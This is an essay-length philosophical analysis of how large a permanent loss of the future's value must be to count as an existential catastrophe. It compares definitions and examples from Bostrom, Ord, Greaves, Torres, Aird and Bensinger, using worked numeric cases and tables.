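# How much of the future's value must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential

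## What can be an existential catastrophe besides extinction?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future or destroys a large enough part of its value. Human extinction is the obvious example, but philosophers who work on the long-term future also use the term for some disasters that people would survive. They disagree about how bad such a disaster has to be. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", but he didn't give a number for how large a loss counts as drastic.

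Suppose an event leaves people alive but reduces the future's value to 5% of what it would have been. That is surely a drastic loss. If 90% of the value remains, "drastic" seems too strong, although the lost 10% may be worth more than everything humanity has achieved so far. If 50% remains, the ordinary meaning of "drastic" doesn't settle whether the word applies.

### Risk, catastrophe, extinction

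An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens, but writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points to a paper on pandemics that assumes each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this would mean that most of these pandemics carry no danger of extinction, which is very unlikely to be the intended meaning.

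A risk can exist even where no catastrophe was ever possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because nobody could rule out the disaster with the knowledge of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In a talk the year before, he put the risk over the coming century at roughly one in six, mostly from engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and unforeseen dangers. To use such an estimate, one has to know which events it covers. It includes extinction, but how many survivable disasters it includes depends on what counts as destroying potential.

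Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. It also wouldn't be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, so "humanity" in this debate includes human beings and any successors, biological or not, that carry on what is valuable about them. The word doesn't restrict whose interests count. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean to leave out other animals or the environment.

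"Global catastrophe" is a looser term with a much lower threshold. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* takes its definition from a 2008 book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who count a disaster that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, but not one that kills 10,000 or costs 10 billion, and leave the range in between vague. An influenza pandemic could easily be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. An existential catastrophe could also happen without a global one, if people willingly settled into a world order built on some deeply mistaken ideology and could never get out of it. This need not kill anyone or shrink any economy, and the people living through it might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

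### Three disasters that people would survive

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses an example to argue that extinction should not be the only kind of existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime had already done most of the damage by then, and something was bound to kill everyone sooner or later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took hold.

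It seems right to count such a regime as an existential catastrophe. On the view these writers share, extinction is so bad mostly because it closes off everything that might have come afterwards, and such a regime closes off nearly as much.

[Correction: the opening of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "The example is persuasive. What makes extinction so bad, on the view these writers share, is mostly that it closes off everything that might have come afterwards, and a regime like that closes off nearly as much."]

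The most common example is a permanent worldwide tyranny, which Ord calls "a world in chains". It counts as existential mainly because it is permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years as a horrible but endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Past tyrannies have all been of this kind, but a future regime might have surveillance or other technology good enough to let it put down every revolt for as long as there are people.

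Civilization could also collapse and never recover. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. This scenario needs an explanation for why recovery never happens. One possible reason, which Bostrom gives, is that industrial society has already used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach. However, survivors might inherit a good deal of knowledge from their predecessors. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, says that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse. If they do, the event was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, a distinction the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* page also makes.

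A permanent halt to progress could also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody is miserable. Bostrom imagines technology levelling off somewhat above where it is now, perhaps because a stable world government blocks further change. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, accepts that keeping civilization permanently in its present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could otherwise have done far better. He compares this to parents' decision not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may lose most of what its life could have been.

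The halt is the hardest of these cases to judge. Billions of people might go on living about as well as people do today for hundreds of millions of years, and whether that is a drastic loss depends on what they would otherwise have had.

### Potential, expected value and lock-in

Ord thinks of humanity's potential as all the futures that remain open to it, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. A permanent tyranny would reduce these to a few bad futures, much as extinction would reduce them to a single future without people.

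But a regime might be very hard to overthrow without being impossible to. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord put it, potential isn't binary. This is why some writers prefer to use the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Suppose there are only two possible futures, a flourishing one worth 100 units and a ruined one worth nothing. If the flourishing future has a 60% chance, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. If a dictator then seizes the world and the chance of ever reaching the flourishing future drops to 6%, the expected value falls to 0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 0 = 6. But the flourishing future is still possible, so someone who equates potential with the best future still open would have to conclude that the coup has not reduced humanity's potential.

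Measuring the percentage of the future's value that a catastrophe destroys requires a zero point. Greaves sets zero at immediate, painless extinction, so the value of humanity's future is the value that such an extinction would remove. A sufficiently cruel tyranny could therefore destroy more than 100% of that value, by making the future worse than no future.

Lock-in is a state of the world that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to leave once in it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves calls extinction a really good example, since an extinct species almost certainly won't come back. But lock-in need not be disastrous. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space among the things people might soon settle permanently. A slightly unfair division of those resources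 could last forever and still leave most of the future's value intact. *Beyond Existential Risk* also raises the question of why, if survivable disasters count, only drastic ones should.

### Why the far future weighs so much

All of this assumes that most of the value at stake lies far in the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations from existing.

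If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, the future would contain 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Losing a tenth of that future would mean losing ten thousand times as many lives as the roughly 10¹¹ lived so far, so it would be strange to call a 10% loss small.

Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, for a future in which people settle space and most minds run on computers. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a halt in progress followed by a billion good years on Earth would preserve all of the value in the smaller estimate, but only about one part in 10³⁶ of the value in the larger one.

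These sums depend on moral premises that Bostrom sets out: lives usually have positive value, the value of separate lives adds up, and it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Many people reject at least one of these premises. On a "person-affecting" view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so it is unclear how bad extinction is for people who never come to exist. Others give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Still others think humans harm animals so much that an early end to humanity would be an improvement. Greaves notes that even these critics would probably want a word for disasters on the scale of a permanent tyranny.

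Some reasons to protect the future don't depend on adding up lives. Ord appeals to what the living owe to the generations that built their world, and Bostrom cites Robert Adams, a philosopher who saw the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves loyalty. These views can provide reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe that are as strong as those from Bostrom's arithmetic. But they are much less useful for setting a threshold, because it's hard to say what 50% of a shared project would be.

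### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who defines existential catastrophe has to decide how much humanity must lose, compared with what, and for how long. The benchmark is the quantity the loss is compared with, and the threshold is the fraction of it that must be lost.

The threshold and the benchmark don't mean much without each other. In the invented coup, expected value fell by 54 units, which is 90% of the expected value beforehand but only 54% of the value of the flourishing future. With a threshold of 80%, the coup is an existential catastrophe by the first benchmark but not by the second. People who agree on the facts and the threshold could therefore still disagree about whether the coup is an existential catastrophe, because they use different benchmarks.

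A tyranny that lasted ten thousand years, about twice as long as all of written history to date, would take up only a thousandth of one percent of a billion-year future. If the people who came after it recovered fully, hardly any of the future's value would be lost.

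## What did Bostrom's wordings say about the size of the loss?

Bostrom put no number on "drastically", but he gave many hints, which don't all suggest the same amount. In his 2002 paper he sorted disasters by severity, then described several ways humanity could survive and still lose its future, often adding a phrase about how much value would remain. In 2013 he reworded the definition and redid the classification.

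### The grid of 2002

Bostrom describes a risk by its scope (how many people it endangers), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which together give six categories. Personal risks include a stolen car (endurable) and a fatal car crash (terminal). Local risks include a recession in one country (endurable) and a genocide (terminal). The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom uses "existential" for the sixth category, risks that are both global and terminal.

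Bostrom calls a risk terminal if it would either kill its victims or cripple them irreversibly, and so "radically reduce their potential" to lead the lives they want. He counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal for a person, and genocide and permanent enslavement as terminal for a whole people.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, again likens the drastic destruction of humanity's potential to a life sentence or severe brain damage. The comparison suggests roughly how large a loss he had in mind. A life sentence removes most of what a prisoner had hoped for, but not 99% of what makes a life worth living, since the prisoner may still read, make friends and have good days. If humanity's case is similar, a drastic loss takes most of the potential but need not take nearly all of it.

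An endurable disaster is one that the victims can recover from or find some way to live with. Bostrom counts the ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable on the global scale, where the victim is humankind as a whole, even though many people would not endure it and he says it could be terminal on the local scale for persecuted ethnic groups. He also counts a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as endurable, and a worldwide dark age, provided it passes.

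Bostrom lists threats to biodiversity as endurable, even though an extinct species doesn't come back. So a permanent loss makes a risk existential only if it is also radical.

Elsewhere in the paper Bostrom writes that existential disasters have "major adverse consequences" for civilization, and that these last forever. This describes what existential disasters have in common, and it doesn't follow that every major and lasting setback is existential. If it were the definition, the threshold would be very low, because a permanent loss of a tenth of the future's value would surely be a major consequence.

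### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four kinds. Three depend on the idea of posthumanity, by which he means a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer and have much greater mental and physical powers than people do now.

A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, for example through nuclear war, an engineered virus or an asteroid. The word "drastically" doesn't apply to bangs, because it's in the half of the definition that covers outcomes with survivors. Bostrom adds that if it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide shouldn't count as an existential disaster.

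In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman. Collapse without recovery and a permanent halt to progress are both crunches, whether a world government causes the halt or the technology is too difficult. Bostrom doesn't say how much value remains in a crunch. His examples range from a primitive society to the comfortable, static world of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, so he must have thought that most of what humanity could hope for depended on becoming posthuman. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is already close to the best possible would see a much smaller loss in the comfortable cases.

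Shrieks are scenarios in which humanity becomes posthuman, but only within "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In Bostrom's first example, an upload (a human mind copied onto a computer) makes itself more and more intelligent until it can impose its preferences on everyone. He writes that the resulting world may well realize "only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable". In another example, an intolerant world government with mistaken religious or ethical convictions chooses to realize "only a very small part" of the good things a posthuman world could contain.

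In what Bostrom calls a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises, but the things people value gradually and irrevocably either disappear completely or survive "to only a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved".

Bostrom's main example is evolutionary. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so those that put all their resources into growth would tend to outcompete the "hobbyists", who spend some of theirs on things that are worthwhile but unproductive. If property rights held up almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Bostrom isn't sure whether to call this a whimper. He says it would be one if the lost potential were "great enough", which implies a threshold but doesn't specify it.

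Bostrom also considers a civilization that flourishes for an astronomically long time and then dies out because the universe has no more usable resources. He says this is not a whimper, because humanity could by then have realized "a good part of its potential". On this account, a future that realizes a minuscule part of what was possible is an existential catastrophe, unlike one that realizes a good part. He doesn't say whether a future that realizes a third would count.

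One passage suggests a lower threshold. Bostrom supposes, for the sake of argument, that a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that it includes as many as possible of the people alive today. On that assumption, he says, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster if nearly everyone now living had died by then. In a footnote he adds that, if so, the current 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster.

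The eighty-year delay removes "a large portion" of what is desirable and leaves the rest. If that portion were 60%, the remaining 40% could hardly be called an extremely narrow band. Bostrom doesn't endorse the assumption and says it raises a deep problem about value that he won't try to resolve, so the passage is weak evidence. Still, it shows that he was willing to call an outcome a shriek when much of the value might survive.

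### From "curtail" to "destruction"

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His 2002 definition used "curtail" rather than "destruction" and did not include the word "desirable".

"Destruction" seems to require a greater loss than "curtail". Someone can curtail a holiday by going home halfway through, but destroying something normally leaves little of it usable. A reader who had only the two definitions might decide that cutting the future's value to 40% would drastically curtail humanity's potential without destroying it.

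Bostrom almost certainly didn't mean to raise the threshold, though. He cites the 2002 paper as the source of the new wording, and that paper's abstract already mentions threats that could "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". He still used the old verb in 2013, when he wrote that an existential catastrophe would end the project of humanity's future or "drastically curtail its scope for development". He also describes the catastrophe there as a "permanent and drastic failure" to realize that potential. He seems to treat all of these as the same idea. The phrase "drastic destruction" would also be odd if destruction were always total.

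Greaves reads the definition loosely too. Bostrom, Greaves notes, strictly speaking defines only the risk and leaves readers to work out what the catastrophe is. Greaves considers the implied definition of catastrophe essentially equivalent to Ord's shorter one, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which doesn't contain the word "drastic".

The addition of "desirable" matters more for what counts as a loss than for how large the loss must be. Machines that replaced humanity, spread through the galaxy and built wonders, but had no conscious experience, might seem to fulfil the potential of intelligent life, yet they would do very little for its potential for *desirable* development if, as many people think, nothing in a universe without experience is good for anyone. Bostrom's 2002 definition of a shriek already included desirability, so here too the new wording mostly makes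 explicit what he had meant before.

Bostrom did change how he treated extinction. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly harmless according to some theories of value, and he said that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be bad all things considered. So the size of the loss matters only in disasters that people survive. In the FAQ he goes further and counts extinction as a catastrophe if it comes before humanity has "fully realized" its potential for creating value. Read literally, that includes an extinction that comes after 95% of the value has been realized.

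### The four classes of 2013

In his new classification, Bostrom sorts existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. He defines technological maturity as having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible.

| Class | What happens | Bostrom's words on the size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | None |
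| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | "a prima facie enormous loss" |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | "but a small part of the value that could otherwise have been realised" |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | No ruination if humanity has first realized "a reasonably large part of its potential" |

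The old kinds mostly reappear under new names. Crunches have become permanent stagnation, which includes collapse without recovery, a plateau, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. Shrieks have become flawed realization. Bostrom splits whimpers between two classes. He counts wasteful evolutionary competition as flawed realization, because it starts well but is bound to decay, and conquest by aliens as subsequent ruination.

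Bostrom comes closest to defining the amount in either paper when he explains "dismally". He says a dismal flaw leaves humanity able to realize "but a small part" of the value it could otherwise have had. He later describes a civilization that uses its mature technology poorly, so that the value it achieves is "but a small fraction of what could have been achieved". In ordinary English, 5% is a small part of something, and 10% probably is too. People would start to disagree at 25%, and few would call 40% a small part. The natural reading is therefore that a technologically mature civilization suffers an existential catastrophe if it loses something like 80 or 90% of the attainable value.

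The phrase "a small part" is milder than the 2002 wording. It fairly describes a future that realizes a tenth of what was possible, which is too much to call "minuscule" or "extremely narrow". The descriptions of the survivors' future therefore became milder, even though the verb in the definition became harsher. Bostrom never mentions either change, and probably neither was deliberate.

The upper end of the range changed little. The "good part" of 2002 became a "reasonably large part" in the later paper, where Bostrom calls a civilization that realizes this much before physical limits end it an existential success. By either paper's wording, a civilization that realizes 5% of what was possible is an existential catastrophe and one that realizes 75% is not, but one that realizes 35% fits neither description.

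### Are the examples stricter than the definition?

Taken alone, the words "drastically curtail" in Bostrom's 2002 definition could apply to a loss of half the future's value. People would say that a company had drastically curtailed its workforce if it laid off half its staff. But in most of the examples where Bostrom indicates the size of the loss, nearly everything is gone.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom says it is hard to determine which scenarios are shrieks because people disagree about what is desirable. He goes on to describe scenarios that would count "under most reasonable interpretations". Because he chose them as clear cases, the mildest of them doesn't show where the boundary lies.

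However, the strict phrases appear in Bostrom's definitions as well as the examples: "extremely narrow band" in the definition of a shriek, "minuscule degree" in that of a whimper, and "dismally" in that of flawed realization. Bostrom presents the four classes of 2013 as covering the full spectrum of existential risk. If they do, a mature civilization that permanently realizes 35% of the attainable value has not suffered an existential catastrophe, because it isn't dismally flawed and belongs in no other class. This is a good argument for the strict reading, at least where humanity reaches technological maturity.

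Where humanity never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's classes may be looser than his definition. A civilization that settles the galaxy but stops forever at 60% of the productivity that physics allows would count as permanent stagnation, because it never gets close to the feasible maximum. Yet it might realize more than half of the attainable value. Bostrom probably wasn't thinking of such a case, since he describes a plateau as lying "far below technological maturity", but his definition of the class doesn't rule it out.

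The FAQ's argument about technology has a similar effect. Bostrom says that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe because the *full* realization of humanity's potential requires such technology. This reasoning is far too broad, because any shortfall, even 1%, prevents full realization.

The 2013 paper also argues from the absolute size of the loss. Bostrom writes that humanity's future might be astronomically long, so even a persistent inefficiency would add up to a very large loss. This is why he counts flawed realization and subsequent ruination as existential catastrophes even when nobody goes extinct. He adds that a temporary fall in welfare might well be worth accepting to make the long-term use of resources even slightly more efficient. If only the total mattered, permanently wasting 5% of the future's value would qualify. But he also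 says that the survivable classes are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Losing 90% of the future is comparable to losing all of it, and perhaps losing half is too, but losing 5% is not, because it is only a twentieth as bad.

One kind of flawed realization is hard to put a figure on. Bostrom imagines a world that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other "crucial ingredient" of a maximally valuable future. How much of the possible value this world contains depends on how the ingredients combine. Suppose there are just two, happiness and something else, each worth between 0 and 10. If the value of the future is their sum, a world with perfect happiness and none of the other ingredient scores 10 out of a possible 20 and keeps half the value. If the value is their product, the same world scores 0 out of a possible 100. Bostrom doesn't say which he has in mind, though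 only something closer to the product would make the world a dismal failure by his own definition.

The strict reading fits the two papers best, if "strict" means that only a small part of the value remains, rather than almost none. But under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, every future that avoids existential catastrophe is an "okay outcome", so on the strict reading a future that permanently loses 65% of its value would be okay. The looser reading avoids this awkward result and fits the word "drastically", but it implies that his descriptions of shrieks and flawed realizations are exaggerated.

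### Torres's objections

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, criticizes a version of the grid from the 2008 book Bostrom edited with Ćirković. In that version, the scope of a risk can be personal, local, global or "transgenerational", and an existential risk is both transgenerational and terminal.

Torres objects that "transgenerational" doesn't belong on the same scale as "personal", "local" and "global". Those three describe how far a risk's effects reach in space, whereas "transgenerational" describes effects that extend through time. The bombing of Hiroshima was local, but later generations have also had to live with its effects. A mutation that a single person passes on to descendants is both personal and transgenerational. Torres would separate the two scales, so that an existential risk is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.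 A follow-up, *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, repeats the point.

Torres is right about the 2008 grid, but the objection doesn't apply to the 2002 grid, which has no transgenerational row. In that grid, Bostrom included time in the meaning of "terminal" by requiring the damage to be irreversible. According to Torres, Bostrom added the transgenerational row because of ageing. Ageing kills everybody, so the old grid classes it as global and terminal, and therefore existential, even though humanity survives.

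By the time Torres wrote, Bostrom had revised the grid again. In the 2013 version, a trans-generational risk affects many generations, a "pan-generational" one affects all or almost all of them, and only pan-generational risks can be existential. Space and time still share an axis, so Hiroshima and the inherited mutation remain hard to place. This matters little for existential risks, which must be at the far end of both scales.

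Torres also objects that "permanent" is too strong, since it would exclude a disaster that cripples civilization for billions of years before a recovery. The words "almost all" help here, because a disaster that lasts for almost all of humanity's future is pan-generational even if it eventually ends. But the definition still requires permanence, so the grid is less strict on this point than the definition it illustrates.

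Torres also argues that no facts could settle what humanity's "potential" is. A transhumanist might measure it by technology and growth, while an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil it by returning to hunting and gathering. Bostrom largely concedes this. He says existential risk is partly an evaluative concept, like democracy, and that flawed realization and subsequent ruination involve value judgments. He thinks some of those judgments are uncontroversial, and gives the example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. But he defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so a permanent return to hunting and gathering would count as an existential catastrophe even if the primitivist were right about its value.

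In one of Torres's cases, an example of "bad extinction", someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. Its copies become superintelligent, kill every human being, then colonize the cosmos and live happily ever after. Torres says this isn't an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and flourished.

Bostrom has a partial answer. His first example of a shriek is an upload that takes over the world, and if the extremist's copies realize only a narrow range of what is desirable, their future is also a shriek. But if their future is as good as any that humanity could have had, his definition implies that no existential catastrophe occurred, even though everyone alive was murdered. Torres proposes to avoid this by defining existential risk in terms of the current population or any future population "that we care about". This changes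 whose loss counts but doesn't specify how large the loss has to be.

Torres's simpler objection is that people can survive a "terminal" disaster, because in the 2008 grid the word covers both death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. Bostrom had explained his special sense of the word from the start, and in 2013 he replaced it with "crushing", which is much less misleading.

The definition of the new word, "crushing", creates a different problem. Bostrom says a crushing risk is one that causes death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life", and he holds that all the survivable classes of existential catastrophe involve crushing on a pan-generational scale. Yet on a comfortable plateau, people might live as well as they do now, or somewhat better, for as long as the Earth remains habitable. Their quality of life would be drastically lower only in comparison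 with the lives they could have had. The 2002 grid dealt with this case better because a terminal risk in that grid reduces people's *potential* to live as they aspire to, whatever their lives are like now.

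## Must nearly everything be lost, or is a tenth enough?

Bostrom left readers to infer from his definitions and examples how much of the future's value must be lost. Later writers have discussed the question more directly, and their answers range from nearly everything to a tenth.

### What Ord means by destruction

Ord's short definition of an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", but he also includes cases in which the destruction is nearly complete. He explains this in a passage that Aird (2020) quotes in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for Convergence Analysis. One example is a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves room only for "some very minor types of flourishing". Another is a collapse from which humanity has a remote chance of recovering. Ord leaves the thresholds vague, but says of every existential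 catastrophe that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

That sentence contains two conditions with different thresholds. The greater part of humanity's potential is gone once the loss passes 50%, but very little remains only when the loss is close to 100%. Suppose a permanent tyranny destroys 60% of humanity's potential. This meets the first condition but not the second, because the remaining 40% isn't "very little". Ord joins the conditions with "and", so by his wording this tyranny isn't an existential catastrophe.

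The condition about the greater part is redundant, because whenever very little remains, the greater part must have gone. Ord may have included it for emphasis, or he may have had such extreme cases in mind that he didn't consider losses between 51% and 95%. Either way, "very little remains" sets the threshold. The phrase would normally cover 5% and perhaps 10%, but hardly 20%. Bostrom's 2013 wording, that "but a small part" of the value remains, is slightly less strict, because a fifth of an inheritance, for example, is a small part of it but not obviously very little.

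Ord writes of "thresholds" in the plural, which fits his two examples, because one needs a limit on how much flourishing can remain and the other needs a limit on how likely recovery can be. Presumably, a collapse with a 2% chance of full recovery would count as existential but one with a 50% chance wouldn't, because humanity would still have about half of its prospects.

### Why keeping the present forever could count

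Despite setting such a high threshold, Ord counts a permanent continuation of the present state of civilization as a possible existential catastrophe. This may seem odd, because billions of people would go on having friends, raising children and making music, and that doesn't sound like "very little".

But Ord counts locking in the present as an existential catastrophe only if humanity could otherwise have done far better. His test depends on the share of humanity's potential that remains, however large that remainder is. Suppose the present state, continued for as long as possible, is worth 1 unit. If the future could have been worth 100 units, the lock-in leaves only 1% and is an existential catastrophe. If it could have been worth 10, the lock-in leaves 10% and the case is borderline. If it could have been worth only 2, half remains and the lock-in doesn't count. People who agree on the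 threshold may therefore disagree about Ord's own example, an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, because they disagree about how much better the future could have been.

Bostrom (2003) supposes in *Astronomical Waste* that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ people, and he estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. The supercluster could then support 10²³ people at a time. Earth's present population is a little under 10¹⁰. If people could have settled the supercluster but stayed on Earth forever at that size, there would be less than a ten-trillionth as many of them at a time, though their lives might be just as good.

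Someone who expects humanity never to leave the Earth can't appeal to numbers like these. If the population and the length of the future stay the same, a lock-in leaves as little as 10% of the future's value only if lives could have become ten times as good as they are now. Some people believe they could, but this is a much bolder claim than saying life could get a good deal better.

Some of Ord's other examples raise the same difficulty. He lists several kinds of "desired dystopia", which are bad, permanent worlds that people bring about willingly. In one, humanity replaces itself with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel anything. If value requires feeling, almost none remains. In another, people never recognize some key form of harm or injustice. That world could be nearly worthless or worse if the harm falls on most of the beings alive, but much of its value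 might survive if the harm falls on one in twenty. Ord also includes worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, where people might still have long, healthy and affectionate lives. These last two examples meet Ord's stated threshold only if the loss is much greater than it first appears.

### "The vast majority"

Aird agrees with Ord that "existential catastrophe" should cover nearly complete losses, but worries that readers will take "destruction" in Ord's definition to mean complete destruction. He would therefore define the term as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. One reader replied that Ord was aiming for brevity and that the change didn't justify adding four words.

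Aird's amendment doesn't change Ord's concept, since it only moves part of the explanation into the definition. But it is clearer about losses just above half than Ord's sentence is, because a loss of 60% takes a majority of humanity's potential but not the vast majority.

Aird calls permanent losses that don't destroy the vast majority of humanity's potential "non-existential trajectory changes", where a trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is. He stresses that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. Part of his aim is to prevent what he calls concept creep. He thinks people too often describe a risk as existential when the event wouldn't cause a loss that large, which he considers an extremely high bar.

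This class is too broad. It includes both a permanent loss of 60% and a permanent loss of 0.0001%, which is 600,000 times smaller. The 60% loss is much more like extinction than like the 0.0001% loss. Someone who hears only that an event would be a "non-existential trajectory change" doesn't know whether it would be one of the worst things that could happen or a flaw nobody would notice.

### Ninety percent or fifty

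Greaves comes closest to giving a number. In the formal versions of the definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if the loss exceeds a fraction α of the value of humanity's future, where α is "a large fraction". In a footnote, Greaves suggests α might be 90%, "but 50% would also be reasonable". Greaves doesn't choose between them, and thinks some vagueness is desirable. The definition Greaves finally prefers also refers only to "a large fraction".

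With α at 90%, Greaves's definition nearly matches Ord's and Aird's. With α at 50%, it also covers the tyranny in which humanity loses 60% of its potential. The lower figure has some appeal. Past 50%, humanity loses more than it keeps, and no other threshold matches the literal meaning of Ord's phrase "the greater part". A threshold of 50% also suits the ordinary meaning of "large fraction" better than 90% does, since half of a country's harvest is surely a large fraction of it.

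But 50% fits less well with how Greaves arrives at these definitions. Greaves wants the term to cover extinction and the other outcomes that analysts of existential risk consider "similarly bad", and therefore suggests applying it to any event at least "close to as bad as premature human extinction". Losing half of the future's value is half as bad as extinction. Few people would say that a shipwreck that kills 500 people is close to as bad as one that kills 1,000, although they might call the two comparable. If the comparison with extinction defines the category, 90% is the more natural choice. Greaves could keep 50% by reading "close to as bad" loosely, but gives no argument for doing so.

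### Bensinger's tenth

A much lower threshold came up in 2021, in a discussion of a survey about artificial intelligence. For *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger (2021) contacted about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons to do with AI. He based the phrase partly on Bostrom's definition and, like Bostrom, didn't attach a number to it.

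One commenter said that a question about falling short of humanity's *maximum* potential would call for very high probabilities, since people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided asking that. He wrote that losing one galaxy isn't an existential catastrophe, because it is such a small share of the resources humanity could reach, but that losing 10% of the reachable galaxies clearly would be.

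Another commenter, LZ, wasn't sure whether "drastically less" referred to a ratio or an amount. A future that is 99.9% as good as it could have been sounds fine as a ratio. But if the future's possible value is astronomically large, so is the missing 0.1%. Bensinger said he meant the ratio. He pointed out that distant galaxies are moving away from us, so each day's delay in settling space puts hundreds of thousands of stars out of reach. If only absolute amounts mattered, almost anything people do today could have enormous consequences.

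LZ then asked how large the ratio had to be. LZ suggested that some people who care about the long-term future would regard a future with 90% of the possible value as "basically an existential win", and that others might think a drastic reduction starts at 30% or 50%.

Bensinger agreed that keeping 90% of the future's value would be a win, because humanity would have overcome some of the risks that now threaten it. But he thought losing the other 10% would still be an existential catastrophe, since it "qualifies" under Bostrom's original wording. He said a loss of 0.1% would be very bad and well worth preventing, but "isn't quite" existential by that wording.

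The same outcome can be both a win and a catastrophe. A country can win a war in which a tenth of its people die, and its citizens would rightly call those deaths a catastrophe. But they would be less likely to call the war an *existential* catastrophe, because the country and most of its people survived.

Aird guessed that most people took the definition to mean a reduction to 10% or less of what the future could have been. He would have called Bensinger's 10% loss a non-existential trajectory change. He quoted Ord's sentence about how little remains and said that Bensinger's reading differed from Ord's, though he was less sure that it differed from Bostrom's.

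Bensinger accepted that his definition was nonstandard. After looking at Bostrom's later classification, whose four classes don't include milder failures, he concluded that Bostrom's conception was similar to Ord's. So the low threshold isn't a good account of what Bostrom or Ord meant. Bensinger still thought it was slightly more useful, and a more natural reading of "drastically curtail". Aird replied that to him the phrase suggested a reduction to much less than 50%, though he admitted that reading Ord might have influenced him.

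The table shows how each reading would classify permanent losses of different sizes. Ord and Aird give no figures, so their column is based on the ordinary meaning of their words.

| Value lost for good | Ord and Aird | Greaves, at 90% | Greaves, at 50% | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Existential | Existential | Existential | Existential |
| 60% | Not existential | Not existential | Existential | Existential |
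| 40% | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential | Existential |
| 10% | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential | Existential |
| 0.1% | Not existential | Not existential | Not existential | Not quite existential |

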